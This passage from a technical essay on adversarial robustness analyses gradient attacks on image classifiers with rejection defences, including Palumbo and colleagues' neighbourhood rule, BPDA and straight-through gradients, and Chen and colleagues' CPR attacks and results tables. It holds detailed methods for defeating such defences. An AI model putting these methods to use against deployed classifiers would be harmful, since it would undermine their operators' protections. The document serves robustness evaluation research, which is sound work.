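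*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) sets out a common remedy for a function that jumps, which is to replace the step with a smooth curve such as the logistic function. This would work for a confidence threshold, because the step acts on the top class probability, which already varies smoothly with the input. Under the neighbourhood rule, the attacker first has to find a smooth quantity that measures how close $z$ is to acceptance.

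### An example on a line

Suppose that inputs are points on a line and there are two classes, −1 and +1. The network gives class +1 the probability

$$\sigma(4z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4z}},$$

so the only decision boundary is at 0. The clean input is $x = -0.5$ and its true label is −1. With a budget of $\varepsilon = 1$, the attacker can reach any point from −1.5 to 0.5. The rejection radius is $r = 0.3$.

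The defence accepts the clean input, which is 0.5 away from the boundary. It rejects everything between −0.3 and 0.3, so an attack succeeds if $z$ is above 0.3. The attacker can raise $z$ no higher than 0.5. The slope of $A$ is zero at the clean input, throughout the rejected band and among the successful attacks.

### Turning acceptance into a distance

Palumbo and colleagues start from the fact that the rule accepts $z$ when the nearest change of label is at least $r$ away. Their attack estimates this distance with a search of its own. It needs a score that is highest on the decision boundary, and they use the second-highest class probability minus the highest:

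$$b(z') = p_{\text{second}}(z') - p_{\text{highest}}(z').$$

This boundary score is never positive and equals 0 exactly where the top two classes tie, so it is at its maximum on the boundary. The 2023 preprint by Palumbo and colleagues uses the word "minimized" here, which must be a slip, since the attack described in the same passage searches for the maximum.

Now let $p(z)$, without a subscript, be the point with the highest boundary score within distance $r$ of $z$. The attacker maximises

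$$J(z) = L(z, y) + \lambda\,\|z - p(z)\|, \qquad p(z) = \arg\max_{\|z'-z\| \le r} b(z').$$

The cross-entropy term rewards a wrong label, and the distance term rewards avoiding rejection. If the boundary passes within $r$ of $z$, then $p(z)$ lies on it, and the attacker gains by moving $z$ away from it. If the boundary is out of reach, $p(z)$ normally lies on the edge of the ball, on the side facing the boundary, and the distance reaches its maximum, $r$. Palumbo and colleagues therefore treat a distance of $r$ as acceptance. They set $\lambda = 1$ and run the inner search for ten PGD steps, each 15% of the rejection radius.

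On the line, the boundary score is $b(z') = -|\tanh(2z')|$. For any $z$ between −0.3 and 0.3, the best point is the boundary itself, so $p(z) = 0$. Further out, it is the end of the interval nearer to 0. The exact distance is therefore

$$|z - p(z)| = \min(|z|,\, 0.3).$$

Its slope is −1 between −0.3 and 0, +1 between 0 and 0.3, and zero outside the band.

At the clean input, the avoidance term is flat and only the cross-entropy moves the attacker. Between −0.3 and 0, the avoidance term pushes the attacker back toward the clean input, as in the cat example. The cross-entropy is $\log(1+e^{4z})$, with slope $4\sigma(4z)$, which rises from 0.93 at −0.3 to 2 at the boundary. With $\lambda = 1$, the two slopes nearly cancel at −0.3, but the cross-entropy slope soon becomes larger, so an attacker taking steps of any ordinary length gets through. With $\lambda = 2$, the total slope is negative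 from −0.3 to 0, and an attacker taking steps of 0.1 gets to about −0.3 and then moves back and forth there.

In this case, the objective with $\lambda = 2$ is worth 0.86 at −0.3 and 2.73 at 0.5, so its maximum is a successful attack, but gradient steps from the clean input can't reach it. Like the selective attack of Bryniarski and colleagues, the attack by Palumbo and colleagues removes the barrier by setting $\lambda$ to zero while the label is still correct. This may be part of why they saw little sensitivity to $\lambda$.

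Reusing the defence's own search, which maximises cross-entropy against the current label, would make the avoidance term useless on the line, because the search would always end 0.3 from $z$. At $z = 0.1$, for example, the current label is +1, and cross-entropy against it is highest at −0.2, the far left of the interval. The same happens for every $z$ because cross-entropy keeps rising after the search crosses the boundary. The boundary score peaks on the boundary, so a search that maximises it would not continue past that point.

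In practice, the choice between the boundary score and cross-entropy made less difference than the line suggests. When Palumbo and colleagues attacked a fixed CIFAR-10 classifier, they measured a robust accuracy of 45.8% with the boundary score and 47.0% with cross-entropy. However, their attack does not use the exact gradient of the distance, and the line shows only what that gradient would do.

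### The best value and the best location

An inner search returns the highest score it found and the point where it found that score. The attacker can easily differentiate the score, but the avoidance term depends on the point.

To see why the value is easier, write each nearby point as $z' = z + \delta$ and let

$$V(z) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le r} b(z+\delta).$$

If the attacker moves $z$ slightly, the score at the current best offset $\delta^*$ changes, and the best offset may change as well. This second change has no first-order effect on $V$. Since $\delta^*$ was already the best choice, a tiny shift away from it gains nothing. The attacker can therefore compute the gradient as if the offset were constant:

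$$\nabla V(z) = \nabla b(z + \delta^*).$$

This takes one ordinary backward pass through the network, and the attacker doesn't need to know how the search arrived at $\delta^*$.

Economists call this kind of result an envelope theorem. The version for a maximum over a fixed set is Danskin's theorem, which *Semi-differentiability of generalised $L^\infty$ envelopes with applications to supremal functionals* (2026) traces to 1966. To state it in general, let $V(z) = \max_{\delta \in D} F(z,\delta)$, and let $D^*(z)$ be the set of offsets that attain the maximum. As *Barycentric Weak Inner-Product Gromov-Wasserstein* (2026) sets out, it is enough that $D$ is compact and that $F$ and its gradient in $z$ are continuous in both variables. Then $V$ has a slope in every direction $d$, and it equals

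$$V'(z; d) = \max_{\delta \in D^*(z)} \nabla_z F(z,\delta)\cdot d.$$

If only one offset attains the maximum, this reduces to the ordinary gradient above. If several do, and their gradients differ, $V$ has a slope in each direction but no gradient.

The set $D$ must not depend on $z$. *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (2021) gives an example where this kind of dependence makes the gradient wrong. The example maximises $-y^2 + y + 2x + 2$ over all $y$ with $y + x \ge 0$. Differentiating with $y$ held constant gives a slope of 2 in $x$. But at $x = -1$ the true slope is 3, because the constraint keeps $y$ above its unconstrained optimum of ½ and raising $x$ loosens the constraint.

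The definition of $V$ above uses offsets because the ball around $z$ also moves with $z$. If an attacker instead writes the search as a maximum of $b(z')$ over $z' \in B_r(z)$ and then holds $z'$ constant, the expression no longer contains $z$. Its gradient with respect to $z$ is zero everywhere, and the attack fails without an error message.

The table gives the value and the location at four points on the line.

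| $z$ | Label | Decision | $p(z)$ | Distance | Slope of distance | $V(z)$ | Slope of $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1 | accept | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.38 | 1.71 |
| −0.2 | −1 | reject | 0 | 0.2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | +1 | reject | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | +1 | accept | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.20 | −1.92 |

Whenever the boundary is within reach, the best score is exactly 0, so $V$ is flat throughout the rejected band and has a slope only where the defence already accepts. The distance has the opposite pattern, so on this line a rejected attacker can use it to find which way to move, which the value of this score does not show. Palumbo and colleagues therefore have a good reason to use the location, even though it is harder to differentiate.

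Another score might avoid the flat region. The 2023 preprint describes an attack that picks a wrong label $y'$ in advance and minimises

$$L(z,y') + \max_{\|\delta\|\le r} L(z+\delta,\, y').$$

The second term is small only if the network gives $y'$ everywhere in the ball, in which case the defence accepts $z$ with the wrong label. The term uses the value of the inner search, so Danskin's theorem gives its gradient. On the line, with $y' = +1$, the search always picks the left end of the interval, and the term is $\log(1+e^{-4(z-0.3)})$. It falls as $z$ moves from the clean input to 0.5, with no barrier or flat stretch. The attack succeeds once the term drops below $\log 2$.

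A neighbourhood search therefore doesn't rule out a usable gradient, but the attacker has to run a separate attack for each wrong label, which means nine on CIFAR-10. The preprint reports that the location-based attack was stronger, but its results table has no row for the per-label attack, and the 2024 version leaves that attack out of the comparison, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the claim.

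The gradient of a value is also only as reliable as the inner search. The same is true in adversarial training, where a network learns from images that PGD has just attacked. The gradient there is with respect to the weights, and Mądry and colleagues justify it with Danskin's theorem. They acknowledge that PGD may find only a local maximum, but argue that the theorem still holds for a smaller set of perturbations within which that maximum is the highest. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply when the search is inexact, but reports that the training works well in practice. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), however, shows that a wrong inner point can give a direction of zero, which stops the outer search.

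### Differentiating the location

The usual tool for the derivative of a best point is the implicit function theorem. At a smooth maximum inside the allowed region, the gradient is zero, and it must stay zero as the problem changes. *On Differentiating Parameterized Argmin and Argmax Problems with Application to Bi-level Optimization* (2016) differentiates this condition to find how the best point moves. For the best $\delta$ in a function $F(z,\delta)$ the result is

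$$\frac{\partial \delta^*}{\partial z} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial \delta^2}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial \delta\,\partial z}.$$

Differentiating the optimal value found by a search takes only first derivatives, but differentiating the point where that optimum occurs requires second derivatives and inverting a matrix. For a CIFAR-10 image, the matrix has 3,072 rows and columns.

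For the neighbourhood search, the formula simplifies when the best point is inside the ball. The score depends on $z$ and $\delta$ only through their sum, so both second derivatives are the same matrix $H$, and the formula gives $\partial\delta^*/\partial z = -I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. When the attacker moves $z$ slightly, the offset changes by the opposite amount, so $p(z) = z + \delta^*$ stays where it is. This happens because the location of a local optimum of the score doesn't depend on where the ball is centred. The gradient of the Euclidean distance between $z$ and $p(z)$ is then the unit vector pointing from $p(z)$ to $z$.

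On the edge of a Euclidean ball, the gradient of the score is no longer zero. It points straight outward, so that $\nabla b(p) = \mu\,(p - z)$ for some positive number $\mu$. Differentiating this condition, together with $\|p - z\| = r$, gives

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z} = I + (\mu I - THT)^{-1}\,TH,$$

where $T$ is the matrix that removes the component of a vector along $p - z$. The best point now follows the attacker, and it also slides around the edge by an amount that depends on the curvature of the score. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball with the best point at a corner, there is no sliding and $p$ simply moves along with $z$.

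This second-order detail does not affect the gradient of the avoidance term. As long as the best point stays on the edge, its distance from $z$ is the constant $r$, so the gradient is zero. Even an exact and computationally heavy calculation of $\partial p/\partial z$ would not change this, because the terms cancel.

The inside case has a more serious problem. The formula requires a smooth maximum and an invertible $H$, and the boundary score has neither, because it has a sharp ridge along the boundary, like $-|\tanh(2z')|$ at 0. We can smooth the ridge by maximising $-q(z')^2$ instead, where $q$ is the signed gap between the top two probabilities. The boundary points are still the maximisers, but the matrix of second derivatives there is $-2\,\nabla q\,\nabla q^{\mathsf T}$, which has rank one. This matrix is invertible in one dimension, where $p(z) = 0$ is the only answer, but not in two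 or more, because the score doesn't change along the boundary. The theorem therefore doesn't determine where the best point is or how it moves.

Palumbo and colleagues state that the avoidance term is not differentiable with respect to the input. This is fair for images but slightly too strong on the line, where the exact distance has a slope everywhere except at −0.3, 0 and 0.3. The attacker can instead invent a derivative, differentiate the steps of the search rather than its result, or hold the result constant.

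### When the best point jumps

A second decision boundary can make the best point, $p(z)$, jump abruptly even on a line. Suppose that class +1 now ends at 0.8, with −1 again beyond it, and that the boundary score near 0.8 mirrors the score near 0. The defence accepts the points between 0.3 and 0.5. At $z = 0.39$, the left boundary is closer, and the best point is the left end of the search interval, at 0.09. At $z = 0.41$, the right boundary is closer, and the best point is the right end, at 0.71. Moving $z$ by 0.02 therefore moves $p(z)$ by 0.62.

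By the maximum theorem, which *Online Nonnegative Matrix Factorization with General Divergences* (2016) states for problems of this kind, such jumps happen only where the best point isn't unique. At $z = 0.4$ there are two best points, 0.1 and 0.7. The exact distance is 0.3 on either side of the jump, so the avoidance term stays flat. But an attacker who uses $p(z)$ to choose a direction will get opposite directions on the two sides.

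The value $V$ is continuous but has a kink at 0.4. The boundary score has a slope of −1.92 at one best point and +1.92 at the other. Danskin's formula takes the larger of the two slopes in each direction, so $V$ rises at a rate of 1.92 whether the attacker moves left or right. If the search has returned only the point at 0.1, where the slope is −1.92, an attacker trying to lower $V$ would move right and raise it instead.

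Adversarial training can fail in the same way. Mądry and colleagues derive from Danskin's theorem the corollary that stepping against a nonzero gradient at any one inner maximiser lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the loss may increase whatever the learning rate. The corollary holds when the maximiser is unique. When there are several, the slope of the worst-case loss in any direction depends on all of them, but PGD returns only one.

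### Ties along the boundary

Ties in the boundary score are normal when the boundary is within reach. If the second boundary on the line moves from 0.8 to 0.5, the two boundaries are close enough that the defence rejects every point between them. At $z = 0.2$, both are within the rejection radius and both have a score of exactly 0, so the search may return either one. The distance is 0.2 if it returns the boundary at 0, but if it returns the one at 0.5, the distance is 0.3, which should mean acceptance.

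A two-dimensional example with a single boundary shows that the maximiser $p(z)$ need not be unique. Suppose the boundary is the vertical axis and the attacker is at $(0.1, 0)$, the centre of a Euclidean ball of radius 0.3. The points of the axis inside the ball run from about $(0, -0.28)$ to $(0, 0.28)$, and they all score 0, the maximum. Their distances from the attacker range from 0.1, the true distance to the boundary, to 0.3, and the definition of $p(z)$ does not favour the nearest one. For an image, the maximisers form a surface with thousands of dimensions instead of a line.

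The point the attacker gets depends on how the search runs. In practice PGD rarely lands exactly on the boundary, so it returns whichever of its steps came closest. The starting point can matter even more. Suppose the search starts at a random point in an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $r$ around a CIFAR-10 image, and the attacker also measures distance in $\ell_\infty$, as the largest change to any colour value. With 3,072 values moved at random, the largest change is on average 99.97% of $r$ before the first step. About 300 values start more than nine-tenths of the way to the limit, and the search will push many of them further out. The measured distance is therefore close to $r$ however near the boundary is.

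Starting the search at $z$ itself is much safer. If the boundary is roughly flat nearby, PGD's sign steps, which change every value by the same amount, reach it by nearly the shortest $\ell_\infty$ route. The measured distance is still coarse because each step is 15% of the radius, and a curved boundary can lead the search to a more distant crossing.

A distance of $r$ therefore does not guarantee acceptance, nor does a shorter distance guarantee rejection. Suppose the network's confidence dips near some point without the label changing, so that the boundary score peaks there at −0.1. If no boundary is within reach and the peak is 0.1 from $z$, the defence accepts $z$ even though the distance is only 0.1. The avoidance term will then push the attacker away from a point that already works, perhaps to a worse one. An attacker can use the distance to steer, but has to run the defence's own check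 on the points along the way to find which ones succeed.

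## Using a substitute derivative for the rejection search

An attacker who can't get a useful derivative from the rejection search can use the derivative of a simpler function instead. The attacker still runs the search exactly as the defence would, so they always know where it ends, then uses the substitute derivative to choose the next step of the attack.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced this method in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* as backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Many defences at the time altered each image before classifying it, for example by compressing it or reducing the number of colour levels. Write $G(x)$ for the altered image and $F$ for the network's output. If $G$ rounds colours to a few levels, its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and so is the derivative of $F(G(x))$. But the altered image still looks much like the original,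 so $G(x) \approx x$, and the attacker can treat $G$ as the identity when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x F(G(x)) \approx \nabla_u F(u)\Big|_{u = G(x)}.$$

This special case is the straight-through estimator. The attack computes $G(x)$ and takes the network's gradient there, then applies that gradient to $x$ as if $G$ were the identity function.

BPDA allows any differentiable substitute that roughly matches the original function. Athalye and colleagues used it against thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. Entry $k$ of $l$ is 1 when the value exceeds $k/l$, and the attack replaced that jump with the ramp $\min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1)$ on the backward pass. (The paper says that rounding the ramp down gives back the encoding, but it must be rounded up.) The defence's developers had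 reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their own attack with a budget of 0.031, and BPDA cut this to 1% with half the budget.

The attacker has to make the substitution only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also made it on the forward pass, the attack was many times weaker against thermometer encoding and useless against PixelDefend, a defence that searches near each image for a more probable one and classifies that instead. Replacing PixelDefend with the identity function on both passes means attacking the undefended network.

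PixelDefend is the closest of these defences to a rejection search because it also searches a small region around its input. Its developers claimed 46% accuracy and dismissed attacks on the whole system because they thought it was too hard to differentiate. BPDA reduced the accuracy to 9%. BPDA succeeded only 45% of the time against Defense-GAN, which uses gradient descent to search a generative network's possible outputs for an image similar to the input.

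### A defence that compares two labels

Chen and colleagues applied the straight-through estimator to a rejection search. Their defence, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), is a version of the neighbourhood rule and works almost exactly like the defence of Palumbo and colleagues. Given an input $z$, it runs $m$ steps of PGD to make the current label $h(z)$ less likely, starting from $w_0 = z$:

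$$w_i = \Pi_{B_r(z)}\Big(w_{i-1} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla L(w_{i-1}, h(z))\big)\Big), \qquad T(z) = w_m.$$

The defence rejects $z$ if the label at the search's end point $T(z)$ differs from $h(z)$. The search has no random start, so the same input always gives the same decision, and an attacker can compute $T$ exactly.

On CIFAR-10, the rejection radius is 0.0055, or about 1.4 on the pixel scale from 0 to 255. Chen and colleagues chose it so that the defence rejects about 5% of the clean validation images that the base classifier gets right. The search takes ten steps of 0.001, and six steps in one direction are enough to reach the edge of the allowed region. Taking more than ten steps made little difference to the measured robustness. On MNIST, the radius is 0.1 and the search takes 20 steps of 0.01.

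### Why a rejection can count as a success for the attacker

The usual error measure doesn't count rejecting a changed input as an error, so a defence can improve its score by rejecting such inputs. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) trains a network to be less confident on attacked images, then rejects inputs that fall below a confidence threshold. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.4 allowed, Chen and colleagues measured its robust accuracy with rejection at 75.5%, and it rejected only 1.8% of clean digits. But for 99.3% of the test digits, it also rejected some version changed by no more than 0.02, so an attacker limited to changes that small could still stop the classifier from answering.

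Chen and colleagues therefore give rejection a loss $\ell(\rho)$ that never increases with the size $\rho$ of the change. The step loss is 1 up to a chosen fraction $\alpha_0$ of the budget $\varepsilon$ and 0 beyond it. The ramp loss, $(1 - \rho/\varepsilon)^t$, falls gradually from 1 to 0. For each image, the loss is 1 if the attacker can get a wrong label accepted, and otherwise it is the highest rejection loss the attacker can cause. The total robust loss is the average over images.

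To cover many costs with one experiment, they measure an error curve. For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$R(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left\{\max_{x' \in B_{\alpha\varepsilon}(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x') = \bot\},\ \max_{x'' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x'') \notin \{y, \bot\}\}\right\}\right].$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this equals the earlier error measure, and at $\alpha = 1$ every rejection within the budget counts as an error. The total robust loss for a step cost is $R(\alpha_0)$, and for a ramp cost it is a weighted average of the curve.

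The attacker has a separate task for each of the two inner maxima. One is to find a rejected input very near the clean one, and the other is to find an accepted input with a wrong label anywhere within the budget. In the example on a line from the previous section, the clean input is at −0.5, the boundary is at 0 and the rejection radius is 0.3. Moving the input by 0.2 gets it rejected, but getting it accepted as +1 takes a move of more than 0.8.

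A small rejection radius limits how much CPR's rejections add to its error. If no attacker can get an image accepted with a wrong label, then in the simplest case the image is more than $\varepsilon - r$ from the boundary. To have it rejected, the attacker must bring it within $r$ of the boundary, which takes a change of more than $\varepsilon - 2r$, or about 65% of the budget with the CIFAR-10 settings. Smaller changes cause rejections only for images that the attacker could already get accepted with a wrong label, so the error curve should stay flat up to about $\alpha = 0.65$.

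### Five objectives

Chen and colleagues designed three attacks to force a rejection and two to get a wrong label accepted. Each maximises one of the expressions below, where $p_{\max}$ is the highest class probability.

| Attack | Goal | Objective | Differentiates through $T$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-Confidence Inner Attack (LCIA) | rejection | $-\log p_{\max}(z)$ | no |
| Consistent-Low-Confidence Inner Attack (CLCIA) | rejection | $-\log p_{\max}(z) - \log p_{\max}(T(z))$ | yes |
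| Prediction-Disagreement Inner Attack (PDIA) | rejection | $\log p_j(z) - \log p_j(T(z))$ | yes |
| High-Confidence Misclassification Outer Attack (HCMOA) | accepted wrong label | $\log p_j(z)$ | no |
| Consistent High-Confidence Misclassification Outer Attack (CHCMOA) | accepted wrong label | $\log p_j(z) + \log p_j(T(z))$ | yes |

LCIA and HCMOA use the network's confidence as a proxy for the outcome of the rejection search. If the network is barely confident in its label at $z$, the search will probably change the label, and the defence will reject. If the network is very confident in a wrong label, the search will probably fail to change it. The attacker therefore only needs to run the search when checking the result.

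The other three include $T(z)$ in the objective. CLCIA lowers confidence at both $z$ and $T(z)$. PDIA looks for an input where class $j$ is likely at $z$ but unlikely at $T(z)$, so that the two labels differ. CHCMOA looks for an input where class $j$ is likely at both. PDIA tries every class as $j$, and the two outer attacks try every wrong class. Each keeps the result with the highest objective. Both low-confidence attacks replace the maximum over class scores $s_i$ with the smooth approximation $\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log\sum_i e^{\tau s_i}$, with $\tau = 100$.

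None of the five needs a tuned weight. Raising the probability of $j$ at $z$ tends to raise it nearby too, so the two terms in CHCMOA usually improve together. This makes CHCMOA easier to optimise than the distance term of Palumbo and colleagues, which, until the attack crosses the boundary, pushes it back toward the clean input.

The line shows the difference. With target class +1, a finished search ends at $z + 0.3$ when the label is −1 and at $z - 0.3$ when it is +1. Treating $T$ as the identity gives CHCMOA the slope

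$$4\big(1 - \sigma(4z)\big) + 4\big(1 - \sigma(4T(z))\big),$$

which is positive everywhere. An attacker taking steps of 0.1 from the clean input goes right until he reaches 0.5, where the defence accepts the wrong label. HCMOA gets there too, using only the first term.

As $z$ crosses the boundary, the search reverses direction and the CHCMOA objective drops by 1.2. The drop doesn't affect PGD, because PGD follows the slope, which is positive on both sides. But an attack that rejects any step that lowers the objective would get stuck. It would reject a step from $z = -0.05$, where the objective is about −1.11, to $z = 0.05$, where it is about −1.91, even though the objective is −0.50 at $z = 0.5$.

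### When the straight-through gradient is exact

Chen and colleagues justify using the identity as the substitute derivative by the small radius, which keeps $T(z)$ close to $z$. They assume that the derivative of $T$ is therefore close to the identity. There is a better justification for the case that matters most in CHCMOA.

Write $T(z) = z + \delta(z)$, let $D$ be the matrix of derivatives of $\delta$, and let $g$ be the gradient of $\log p_j$ at the point $T(z)$. The chain rule gives

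$$\nabla_z \log p_j(T(z)) = g + D^{\mathsf T} g.$$

The straight-through estimator keeps $g$ and drops $D^{\mathsf T} g$. It is therefore exact whenever the dropped term is zero.

Now suppose that the current label is the target, $h(z) = j$, and that the rejection search has found the true minimum of $p_j$ in the ball. Then

$$\log p_j(T(z)) = \min_{\|\delta\| \le r} \log p_j(z + \delta),$$

and the term in the attacker's objective is the best value of a search over a fixed set of offsets. By the envelope theorem, if the minimiser is unique, the gradient of this value is $g$, which is exactly what the straight-through estimator returns.

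The dropped term is zero because a small shift in the best offset has no first-order effect on the value. This does not require the derivative of $T$ to be the identity or the radius to be small.

Ties between minimisers are a bigger problem for CHCMOA than for PDIA. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019), which studies attacks that alter both the input and the network, states Danskin's theorem for a minimum. Under this theorem, the slope of the minimum in any direction is the smallest of the slopes at the tied minimisers. PDIA is designed to lower the minimum, so stepping against the gradient at any one of them works. CHCMOA has to raise the minimum, but a step that raises the probability at one minimiser may lower it at another.

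### When it is wrong

At the start of an attack on an image of a cat, the classifier still labels the image "cat", so the rejection search lowers the probability of "cat", while the attacker's objective contains the probability of "dog". The search therefore does not end at a minimum of the quantity the attacker differentiates.

Suppose inputs lie on a line, the attacker's input is at 0.3 and, within a radius of 0.3, the probability of "cat" is lowest at 0.5. A search run to completion ends at 0.5, and would still end there if the attacker moved to 0.31. The probability of "dog" at the end point doesn't change, so the true slope is zero. But if $\log p_{\text{dog}}$ has a slope of −2 at 0.5, the straight-through estimator returns −2 and wrongly pushes the attacker left. Although $T(z)$ is close to $z$, its derivative is 0, while the estimator assumes it is 1. A frozen maximiser would give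 the correct slope here.

The straight-through gradient can be wrong when the search stops before it converges, even when the label is the target. Suppose $\log p_j$ is bowl-shaped, with its lowest point inside the ball, and each search step covers a tenth of the remaining distance to that point. After ten steps, 35% of the distance is left, so the end point moves only 0.35 for each unit the attacker moves the input, and the straight-through gradient is nearly three times too large. In one dimension, this error changes only the size of the attacker's step. With thousands of pixels, the search converges faster in some directions than in others, so the error also changes the direction of the attack.

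CPR complicates this by using sign steps. Each step changes every pixel by a fixed amount, so the total offset can take only a finite number of values and stays constant until some gradient changes sign. Between sign changes, $D$ is zero and the straight-through gradient is exactly right for the search as the defence runs it, whichever class the attacker is targeting. Its errors come only from the jumps in the offset when a sign changes.

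In the cat example, a search taking steps of 0.1 moves to 0.5 and then goes back and forth around it. As the attacker moves right, the end point moves right too for up to 0.1, then drops back by 0.2. The slope is therefore correct over short stretches but wrong over longer ones, where the end point stays near 0.5. With rounding, by contrast, the identity is wrong about the flat stretches but right about the overall trend, which is why BPDA works so well there. Chen and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 with step sizes of 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001. These are at least as long as the search's steps, so the overall trend probably matters more to the attack than the slope between jumps.

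The search can also go in the wrong direction. This happens on the line with target +1 if the log-odds of +1 rise with slope 4 only up to 0.2 and then fall with slope 1, which puts another boundary at 1.0. From $z = 0.21$, the search goes downhill to the right and ends at 0.51, where the label is still +1. The defence therefore accepts $z$, although the boundary at 0 is only 0.21 away. The true minimum is at −0.09, where the gradient would push the attacker right. The straight-through gradient at 0.51 pushes the attacker left, back among the points that the defence rejects, so an attacker who checks only the last step could miss the success at $z = 0.21$.

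Chen and colleagues keep the point with the highest objective from the run, which works in this example but can fail with three or more classes. Suppose the target has probability 0.9 at one input but only 0.45 at its end point, where another class has 0.5. The defence rejects that input. At a second input the target has probability 0.55, and 0.4 at the end point, where it is still the most likely class. The defence accepts the second input with the wrong label, but the attack keeps the first because its objective is higher (−0.90 against −1.51). The attack already computes $T(z)$ at each step, so checking every step for success would require only a comparison of two labels.

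Straight-through gradients have a mixed record against other defences that run an optimisation on each test input. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) divides these into defences that alter the input and defences that alter the network. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019) describes a defence that alters the input with a PGD run before classifying it. In the developers' own tests, BPDA found adversarial examples when the run was short, but was less effective against a longer run. The longer run may be a stronger defence, or the substitute derivative may only have been a worse match for it.

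Evidence from purification defences supports the second reading. These defences try to remove an attacker's changes before classifying the image, often with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) explains that the identity leaves out purification's effect on the gradient. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) differentiated through the whole defence to attack three defences whose developers had relied on BPDA as the strongest test. Accuracy fell to 33.5%, 24.1% and zero, all well below the published figures. The paper recommends using the full gradient wherever memory allows.

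CPR suits the identity substitute better, because its search covers a much smaller region and probably gets close to a true minimum. The only direct evidence is how the attacks performed.

### How the five attacks compared

Chen and colleagues tested CPR on base classifiers trained with ordinary adversarial training (AT) and its variant TRADES. They used 1,000 test images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which contains house numbers from street photographs. The budgets were 0.3 on MNIST and $8/255$ on the others. The table gives robust accuracy with rejection ($\alpha = 0$) under each attack designed to produce a wrong label that the classifier accepts. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks on ordinary classifiers and does not take the rejection rule into account. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

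| Dataset, base classifier | AutoAttack | HCMOA | CHCMOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AT | 97.6% | 97.8% | 96.1% |
| MNIST, TRADES | 98.1% | 98.4% | 95.8% |
| SVHN, AT | 64.2% | 57.5% | 56.7% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 71.1% | 63.4% | 62.9% |
| CIFAR-10, AT | 60.7% | 57.5% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 61.5% | 57.4% | 57.2% |

CHCMOA was the strongest attack in every row, but on CIFAR-10 its lead over HCMOA was only one image in 1,000 for one classifier and two for the other. Differentiating through the search therefore added almost nothing there beyond what HCMOA achieved by aiming for high confidence. The gain was larger on MNIST, at 1.7 and 2.6 points. The rejection radius is a third of the budget on MNIST and a little over a sixth on CIFAR-10, and the result of the search may depend less on confidence at $z$ when the search can go further.

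The next table gives accuracy at $\alpha = 1$, where any rejection within the budget counts as an error, for the attacks that force a rejection. In each case, the wrong labels that the classifier accepted came from the strongest combination of the other attacks.

| Dataset, base classifier | LCIA | CLCIA | PDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AT | 50.9% | 12.3% | 65.8% |
| MNIST, TRADES | 7.6% | 5.1% | 0.4% |
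| SVHN, AT | 42.6% | 49.4% | 43.9% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 51.0% | 56.1% | 54.3% |
| CIFAR-10, AT | 44.4% | 48.3% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 45.9% | 51.1% | 53.1% |

LCIA, which never differentiates through $T$, was the strongest attack in all four rows for SVHN and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, each of the other two attacks was strongest against one of the two classifiers. PDIA was especially inconsistent, since it was the weakest of the three against one MNIST classifier but reduced the other's accuracy almost to zero.

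PDIA may be more sensitive to errors in the substitute derivative because it subtracts one gradient from another of similar size. At the clean input on the line, CHCMOA adds slopes of 3.52 and 2.76, while PDIA with $j = -1$ subtracts 0.48 from 1.24. A 10% error in the $T(z)$ part changes the total by about 4% for CHCMOA and 16% for PDIA.

### What the defence gained

For the final comparison, Chen and colleagues counted an image as broken if any attack in the set broke it. The table gives the total robust loss on CIFAR-10. Two of the rival defences apply a confidence threshold to the same base classifiers. Robust classification with detection (RCD) trains an abstain class. Rectified rejection is Pang and colleagues' method.

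| Defence | Step cost, $\alpha_0 = 0$ | Step cost, $\alpha_0 = 0.1$ | Ramp cost, $t = 2$ | Ramp cost, $t = 2$, budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT, confidence threshold | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.507 | 0.895 |
| TRADES, confidence threshold | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.849 |
| CCAT | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.998 |
| RCD | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.905 |
| Rectified rejection | 0.512 | 0.513 | 0.518 | 0.887 |
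| CPR on AT | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.443 | 0.836 |
| CPR on TRADES | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.438 | 0.787 |

CPR had the lowest loss under every rejection penalty. Penalising rejections within a tenth of the budget left its loss unchanged, as expected from the argument about the rejection radius, but raised the loss for CCAT to 1. CPR still did best at twice the budget, but it failed on most images.

Every figure in the table is a lower bound on the true loss, and the bound may be looser for CPR than for the other defences. The attacks on the other defences use ordinary gradients, whereas the attacks on CPR must either ignore the search or approximate its derivative. If this makes them weaker, some of CPR's lead is due to the weaker attacks.

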